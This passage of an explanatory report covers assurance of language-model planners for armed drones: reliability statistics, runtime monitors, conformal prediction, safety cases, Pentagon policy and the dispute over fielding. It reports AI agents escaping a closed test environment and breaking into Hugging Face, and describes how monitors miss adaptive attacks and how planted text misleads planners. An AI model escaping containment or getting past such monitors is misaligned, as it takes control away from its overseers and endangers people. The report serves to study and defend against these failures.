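| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free missions needed |
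|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Testers can claim with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 missions if it completes about 30,000 missions without a failure. The number needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate. At ten missions a day, 30,000 missions take more than eight years. If one of them fails, testers need about 47,000 missions in total to support the same claim.

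Small tests therefore prove little about how often a monitor will miss an attack. The medical-evacuation monitor stopped all nine attacks in its main test under the strict policy. Kekatos and colleagues give a 95 per cent Wilson interval of 0 to 29.9 per cent for its miss rate. This interval is a standard estimate of the range of true rates that fit a count. A monitor that missed 29.9 per cent of attacks would still have about a 4 per cent chance of stopping nine in a row.

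They also stopped nine attacks on a planner for supply convoys. Kekatos and colleagues built each of these as a counterpart of a medical attack, so the convoy results show that the method can be moved to a new task but add little evidence about the miss rate. They therefore do not pool the two sets, which would give an apparent upper limit of 17.6 per cent. Their 400 random variations, of which roughly half were attacks, lower the limit to 1.8 per cent. All of these attacks belong to seven families, so the limit does not apply to other kinds of attack.

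Testing takes too long to show that software meets very strict reliability targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the example of a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this target fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait, on average, more than a million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

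Extrapolating from past improvement does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli used data from six programs whose developers had fixed bugs one at a time. In one program, the failure rate per input was 98 per cent after the first repair and 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, just finding the last bug that mattered would take 340,000 years. Having several separately written programs vote on each output would help if they failed independently, but testers cannot establish that either. If two programs failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

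Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites a similar warning in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems.

A planner is easier to test than flight-control software in one respect, because it makes far fewer decisions. If it makes ten per mission and needs five seconds for each, one computer could run it through 30,000 simulated missions in about 17 days. A person or program would still have to judge whether each of the 300,000 decisions was right. For a target of 1 in 10,000, the number of runs is manageable, and the main problem is whether they resemble real missions.

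### When the figures lapse

An opponent chooses his cases, so a failure rate measured on random ones does not predict how often he will succeed. Suppose one hostile message in 100,000 misleads a planner. A test with 30,000 random messages would miss the weakness about three times in four, but an opponent who finds that message can send it on every mission. Bensalem and colleagues cite tests in which language models failed to recognise 12 per cent of requests outside their permitted domain. When testers altered the requests to deceive the models, the figure rose to 71 per cent. An assessor who used the 12 per cent figure in the chain rule would badly overestimate safety under attack.

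Testing must also start again whenever the planner is updated. Bensalem and colleagues note that the contracts still apply after a change of model, but that engineers must measure all the probabilities again. Kekatos and colleagues expect the military to buy planners as components that suppliers update on their own schedule. An eight-year test programme cannot keep up with a model that changes every few months. The military could keep one version, but it would then go without later improvements, including better resistance to hostile text.

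An update to the planner requires a new proof of the monitor only if it gives the planner a new way to act. After any other update, engineers have to repeat only the measurements that depend on the planner, such as how often missions end in the fallback or how often the rules fail to cover a harmful plan.

Simulated missions support a claim about the field only if the simulator is close enough to it. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use simulated flights to calibrate a monitor that predicts whether a group of drones will keep to its rule. They explicitly assume that the field differs from the simulator by at most a fixed statistical distance. One such distance, total variation, is the largest difference between any event's probability in the simulator and its probability in the field.

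If that distance is 0.02, a failure with a probability of 0.0001 in simulation could have a probability of up to 0.0201 in the field. Thirty thousand simulated missions without a failure would then support only the claim that the probability of failure in the field is at most about 2 per cent, and a million more would hardly improve it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that engineers often do not know the distance beforehand. In one of their examples, the difference comes from a drone that deliberately departs from the swarm's normal behaviour, and nobody can measure in advance how far an opponent will make it depart. Flights in the field can reduce the uncertainty, but showing that the simulator is accurate to 1 in 10,000 would take about as many flights as testing the failure rate directly.

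### Conformal prediction

Some monitors rely on predictions, such as where a drone will be in five seconds. Conformal prediction puts an interval around a prediction and guarantees how often the interval contains the true value, without assuming anything about how the predictor works.

Suppose engineers want intervals that are right 95 per cent of the time and have 99 flights that they did not use to build the predictor. They measure the prediction error on each flight and sort the errors by size. If the 95th smallest is 4 metres, they allow 4 metres either side of the next prediction. When the next flight's error is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it falls within the first 95 at least 95 per cent of the time.

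This reasoning requires the 100 flights to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the flights is equally probable. Flights under the same conditions meet this requirement. If the enemy starts jamming before the last flight, that flight is no longer exchangeable with the others, and its error may well be the largest.

Even with exchangeable flights, the 95 per cent is an average. The intervals could be right 99 per cent of the time on nine flights out of ten and only 59 per cent of the time on the tenth, and that tenth flight might be the one near the village. To guarantee that the intervals miss on no more than one flight in 10,000, engineers also need data from at least 9,999 earlier flights. With fewer, the method gives an interval of infinite width.

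Researchers have relaxed the requirement in several ways. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method for cases where the mix of conditions changes but their effects do not. If half the test flights were at night but 90% of the missions will be, engineers weight each night flight by 1.8 and each day flight by 0.2. They must know these proportions, and darkness must affect the predictor on missions as it did in tests.

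For other kinds of change, Barber and colleagues choose fixed weights in advance, usually larger for recent data, and prove a limit on how much of the guarantee can be lost:

```
loss ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)
```

Here wᵢ is the weight of flight i, between 0 and 1, and dᵢ, also between 0 and 1, is the total variation distance between the distributions of the data before and after swapping flight i with the new flight. With 99 equal weights of 1 and every d at 0.02, a guarantee of at least 95 per cent falls to at least 93 per cent. On records of Australian electricity use, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90 per cent target for a long period, while the weighted version stayed close to it. But small weights reduce the effective number of flights, so the true success rate can vary more around the target, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction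 and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

Engineers can also widen the intervals to cover every change within an assumed distance, as Zhao and colleagues do. Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, warn that the safety guarantees of planners built on ordinary conformal prediction no longer hold when the environment changes. They use a generative model to produce data for the new environment and widen the intervals to allow for that model's errors. So far they have tested this in simulation.

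None of these methods works against an opponent who can change the data without limit. If every d is 1, the formula allows a loss of 99 percentage points, which leaves no guarantee. Reweighting can also fail in a less obvious way, when an attack doesn't change the inputs used to calculate the weights and the weights therefore don't correct for it. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes such an attack, which exploits a language model's tendency to go along with others.

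### Adversarial testing and safety cases

In adversarial testing, people or programs search for weaknesses that thousands of ordinary flights might never reveal. Kekatos and colleagues found some of the gaps in their monitor this way. Testers can report what access they had, how long they worked and which kinds of attack they tried, and a buyer can compare that effort with what an enemy could do.

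The attack success rate in a test applies only to the attackers tested and what they knew, so it does not give the probability that the enemy will fail. In the RoboGuard tests, the rate rose when attackers knew more about the safeguard.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For the drone near the village, the smaller claims could be the five conditions:

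| Claim | Possible evidence | What has no measurable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances stay within the limits | Wind records, motor tests | Disturbances an opponent creates |
| The rule captures the harm | Review by commanders, example flights | Harms nobody thought of |
| The position error has a known limit | Test flights, independent sensors | How many sensors an opponent controls |
| Every action passes through the monitor | Wiring and network design, a test of each path | Paths missing from the list |
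| The fallback works in time | Braking proof, timing measurements | Whether an opponent has blocked the landing site |

The table mixes proofs, measurements and judgements, and a single percentage would hide the differences between them. If an assessor assigned 99 per cent to "the rule captures the harm" and multiplied it with the rest, the result would rest partly on opinion. It is more informative to state the claim as an assumption, name the person who accepts it and say what would show it to be false. For the sensor claim, that might be a mismatch between the satellite and camera positions that ordinary errors cannot explain. The drone could then treat its position as unknown and stop relying on the 3-metre margin.

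## Standards, law and the dispute over fielding

Official texts determine who has the authority to accept a safety case and what evidence they should see. For an armed drone with a language-model planner, the two most relevant are an aviation standard on runtime assurance and a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons.

### The aviation standard

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), standard F3269 from the industry standards body ASTM, presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, the traditional method in aviation. In design-time assurance, engineers assess the risk each system or component would pose if it failed and show that the aircraft still meets its safety targets. Nobody can do this for a planner with billions of parameters. The standard instead sets out an architecture for using unassured functions, including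 commercial software developed without aerospace standards.

ASTM's stated scope for the standard includes requirements for finding the safe boundaries and deciding what the monitor must cover. The burden of proof shifts to the trusted components of the runtime-assurance system, such as the monitor and the fallback, which must themselves meet design-assurance requirements. A language model would therefore be hard to use as the monitor.

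The first edition of ASTM's standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft and helped companies prepare evidence for a civil aviation authority. The 2021 edition's title refers to aircraft in general, though the committee on unmanned aircraft is still responsible for the standard. ASTM still listed the 2021 edition in August 2026, so it appears to be current.

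F3269 concerns the safety of aircraft, so a military drone that flew safely but bombed the wrong building could still comply. It does not cover ground robots.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban any type of weapon or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the previous edition did not require a human in the loop either.

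The scrutiny a weapon gets depends mainly on whether an operator selects its targets. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy defence secretary can waive this in urgent cases. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need these approvals, and neither do some operator-supervised defensive weapons that attack only equipment. The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles.

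A system directed by a language-model planner could be semi-autonomous or autonomous under the directive. It is semi-autonomous if a commander orders an attack on a particular group of tanks and the planner only decides which drones to send, but autonomous if the planner may choose which vehicles in an area to attack. The directive does not cover an unarmed surveillance swarm, even if a later strike relies on what it finds. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* adds that the directive applies to individual weapon systems, whereas in future the autonomy may lie mainly in the network that connects them. A planner that commands a mixed fleet is an example.

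The definition of failure in the Department of Defense's directive covers failures caused by an opponent's jamming, false signals, decoys, cyber-attacks or infiltration of the supply chain. However, the directive's standard is to keep unintended attacks to an acceptable level while the mission still succeeds, and it specifies that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. The induction proof gives a stronger assurance, but for fewer kinds of harm. The directive prescribes no particular safety architecture, so runtime assurance is one way to meet some of its requirements.

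| Requirement | What runtime assurance can contribute | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Complete an attack within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator | A rule on time and area, with breaking off the attack as the fallback | Whether the commander chose the right limits |
| Work against opponents who adapt | Limits that hold even if the opponent controls the planner | Whether the sensors and the fallback survive the attack |
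| Give operators clear feedback on the system's status | Verdicts, including "unknown" | Whether operators react in time |
| Test again after software changes | A proof that survives most planner updates | How well the new planner carries out orders |
| Allow appropriate human judgement | Enforcement of limits that a person has set | The judgement itself |

The directive also requires the military to monitor fielded weapons for changes that call for new tests. A survey of officials from ten military AI projects by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), suggests that not every project is ready for this. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use.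 The GAO assessed the projects against a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not Directive 3000.09, and some projects were at an early stage. The office that helps to teach the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive, calling for transparent senior reviews and limits on waivers. It also notes that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones too.

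### A revision that is overdue

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline and required a review every year afterwards. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that in April it revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public.

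The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A runtime monitor with a fallback fits that definition well, and so does a human operator who can watch the system on a screen and stop it.

The White House also wants contracts to prevent suppliers from materially changing an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a planner from changing unnoticed between its tests and its missions, but it would also slow updates.

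### Legal reviews, NATO and the EU

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the military acquires or modifies autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Weapons that need senior approval go through a preliminary legal review before formal development and a further legal review before fielding.

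Runtime assurance can make a lawyer's work easier. If engineers have proved that a weapon cannot leave a certain area, and the conditions of the proof hold, the lawyer can rely on that limit without predicting every plan the language model might write. The lawyer still has to consider what the weapon may do inside the area. Updates are also difficult to handle, because the directive does not specify how much a planner must change before an update counts as a modification.

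Reviewers may also have little time. A memo of 28 September 2026 calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of the reviewers receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A lawyer could study a proof and a test report in that time, but nobody could repeat the tests. The memo covers only counter-drone systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later issued a corrected copy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

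NATO's revised 2024 AI strategy calls for an alliance-wide capacity to test, evaluate, verify and validate AI. This capacity would help members check a supplier's claims about a monitor, but the strategy is not a technical standard that a monitor could pass or fail.

The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its rules on risk management and human oversight therefore do not bind the maker of a purely military planner. If the maker also sells the planner for civilian work, such as inspecting power lines, the Act can apply.

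### Four positions on fielding

Runtime-assurance engineers argue that enforced limits make an untrusted planner usable. Shield AI, an American maker of military autonomy software, is building a monitor to the F3269 standard for its Hivemind system. Logan (2025), one of the company's engineering directors, writes in *Resilient Shield* that the real challenge is proving that people can trust autonomy, not getting it to work. The monitor sits between Hivemind and the flight controls, and the same design could supervise a language model.

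Shield AI tested the monitor in three steps in 2025. In June, on a Cessna, it gave correct "pull up" warnings but did not take control. In August, on a small remote-controlled aircraft, Hivemind planned a route into simulated terrain, and the monitor prevented the impact. In November, the company added protection against collisions with other aircraft and flight-tested four kinds of encounter, plus one with traffic on one side and terrain on the other.

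These are useful tests of flight safety, but the November flights located other aircraft from the positions they broadcast, and enemy aircraft have no reason to broadcast their true positions. Shield AI planned to work next on aircraft that do not cooperate. Logan makes no claim about weapons, but Scout AI does, and says its safeguards follow American defence rules and the Geneva Conventions. Jacobs reports that claim but does not describe any monitor that would enforce those rules.

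The second position, which several defence officials expressed to Bloomberg, is that the model should only translate commands. OpenAI set the same limit on its part in the swarm contest. With this limit, conventional software that engineers can analyse decides how the drones behave. The Decoder reported that SpaceX and xAI, by contrast, were working together on the entire project.

Translation still influences where force is used, because the conventional software will also carry out a mistranslated order. An operator who has to confirm the translated order on a map could catch such a mistake. Without that step, a model that only translates may be as dangerous as one that plans.

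Others want to keep generative models, or machines in general, from controlling weapons. Anthropic demanded guarantees that the Pentagon would not use its AI to control autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight. This condition is not a ban, because it would allow such use with adequate oversight. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon refused and insisted that it may use commercial AI in any way that American law allows.

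Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic call for national laws and a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons, whatever software they use. In *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, Gordon (2026) bases her case on recent AI agents, especially the OpenAI agents that escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The incident is strong evidence against trusting a developer's claim that a model is contained. If a planner can only output a short list of commands, the incident is weaker evidence against using it, but only if every command passes through the monitor.

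Companies now risk losing government business if they set conditions. NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies. The introduction to a commentary by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations links this requirement to the dispute with Anthropic. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company in about October 2026, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

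The fourth position is that delay also carries military risks. In a January 2026 speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning the harm done by AI that does not quite do what people intend. The timetable reflects this view. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for drones and robots is to start operating by 1 October 2027. *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (National Law Review) reports that the Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous "fires", its term for artillery and missile attacks, by the 2028 fiscal year.

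Michael Horowitz gives qualified support to fielding the technology, which he considers necessary but hard to verify. As the official responsible for revising Directive 3000.09, he called its basic approach sound, so he seems to want systems to pass the directive's reviews before they are fielded.

Steckler gives the best reason for starting early, which is that using drones in large numbers requires new factories, training and supply lines, and a major war may leave no time to set them up. Yet he wants the Pentagon to modernise testing and oversight instead of eliminating them, because soldiers will not use weapons they do not trust. He also observes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran without bringing strategic success, so the speed AI adds is, by itself, a poor measure of what a military loses by waiting to field it.

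### Whether the crucial rules can be written down

Supporters and opponents of fielding often have different rules in mind. Shield AI can write down the rule "do not hit the ground" and prove that its monitor enforces it. Scout AI refers to the Geneva Conventions, which include rules on combatants and civilians that a monitor cannot check from sensor data alone.

An example from Just Security falls between these two. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

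A monitor could keep the swarm inside an agreed area and end the attack at an agreed time. It could not determine whether a lone tank had belonged to the formation unless a sensor had followed that tank throughout. A commander could therefore restrict attacks to tanks that a drone has tracked continuously. The monitor could check compliance with that rule if the tracking is reliable, but the rule would also prevent many lawful attacks.

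Developers could test the claim that the important rules can be written down, which even successful flight tests cannot settle. Military lawyers who had no part in building the system could sort a real set of rules of engagement into those a monitor can check, those it can only approximate and those that need a person's judgement. Outsiders could then try to make the system cause forbidden harm without breaking the written rules.

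### Whether a human can step in

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The revised targeting doctrine, which NDTV describes in the same report, states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The two are consistent if the statement describes current practice and the doctrine describes possible future practice, but they offer little assurance about a planner fielded in 2028.

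Human control can depend on policy more than on technology. According to Just Security, the maker of the Altius drone reported in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack, although the drone could carry out the whole mission by itself. Somebody has to decide in advance whether such a drone abandons the mission or continues alone if the enemy jams the link. In Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the targets and the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal. Russia reportedly uses the V2U, a drone that finds and attacks targets without an operator. The introduction to Gordon's article mentions a July 2026 attack in which fully autonomous Russian drones killed three people.

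Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot stay within its commander's limits must stop the attack or ask an operator. If the link is jammed, it cannot ask, so it must stop, and a monitor on the drone can enforce that. People who worry about delay object that an enemy could then end attacks by jamming. Those who worry about control may accept that risk, or may accept attacks on targets a person approved before launch if the approval expires soon enough.

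Field trials can inform this dispute by measuring how long links last under jamming, how long operators need to judge a target, and how often a target area changes between approval and attack. For example, if the link works for ten seconds at a time and a careful decision takes 20, the operator has no real control despite being connected.

### Perfect, human or older weapon

The choice of what to compare a system with can decide in advance whether it seems fit to field. No fielded weapon is perfect, and Directive 3000.09 does not require perfection. It is reasonable to demand perfection only for a rule that the induction proof covers.

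Comparing models with people is fairer, but GovAI found that general-purpose models do not yet match human drone operators. Existing targeting is also far from perfect. NDTV mentions a Pentagon investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside an Iranian naval base that killed an estimated 120 children, though it does not establish what part, if any, AI played. The Vals AI test, in which a model often marked a school beside a military compound, would be more informative if human targeting staff reviewed the same photographs under the same time pressure.

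Supporters of fielding can also point to older weapons such as Israel's Harpy drone, which since the early 1990s has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters without an operator choosing each one. Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A planner with a monitor might be more selective, since it could account for a nearby hospital marked on its map. But the Harpy's mistakes are easier to foresee because it reacts to only one kind of signal and cannot follow an instruction painted on a roof.

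A useful trial would test a monitored planner, a human crew and an older weapon on the same missions, with the same jamming and planted text, and count the harm each causes. It would also have to estimate how often commanders would use each one. If a new weapon causes half as much unintended harm per attack but leads to ten times as many attacks, the total unintended harm is five times as high.
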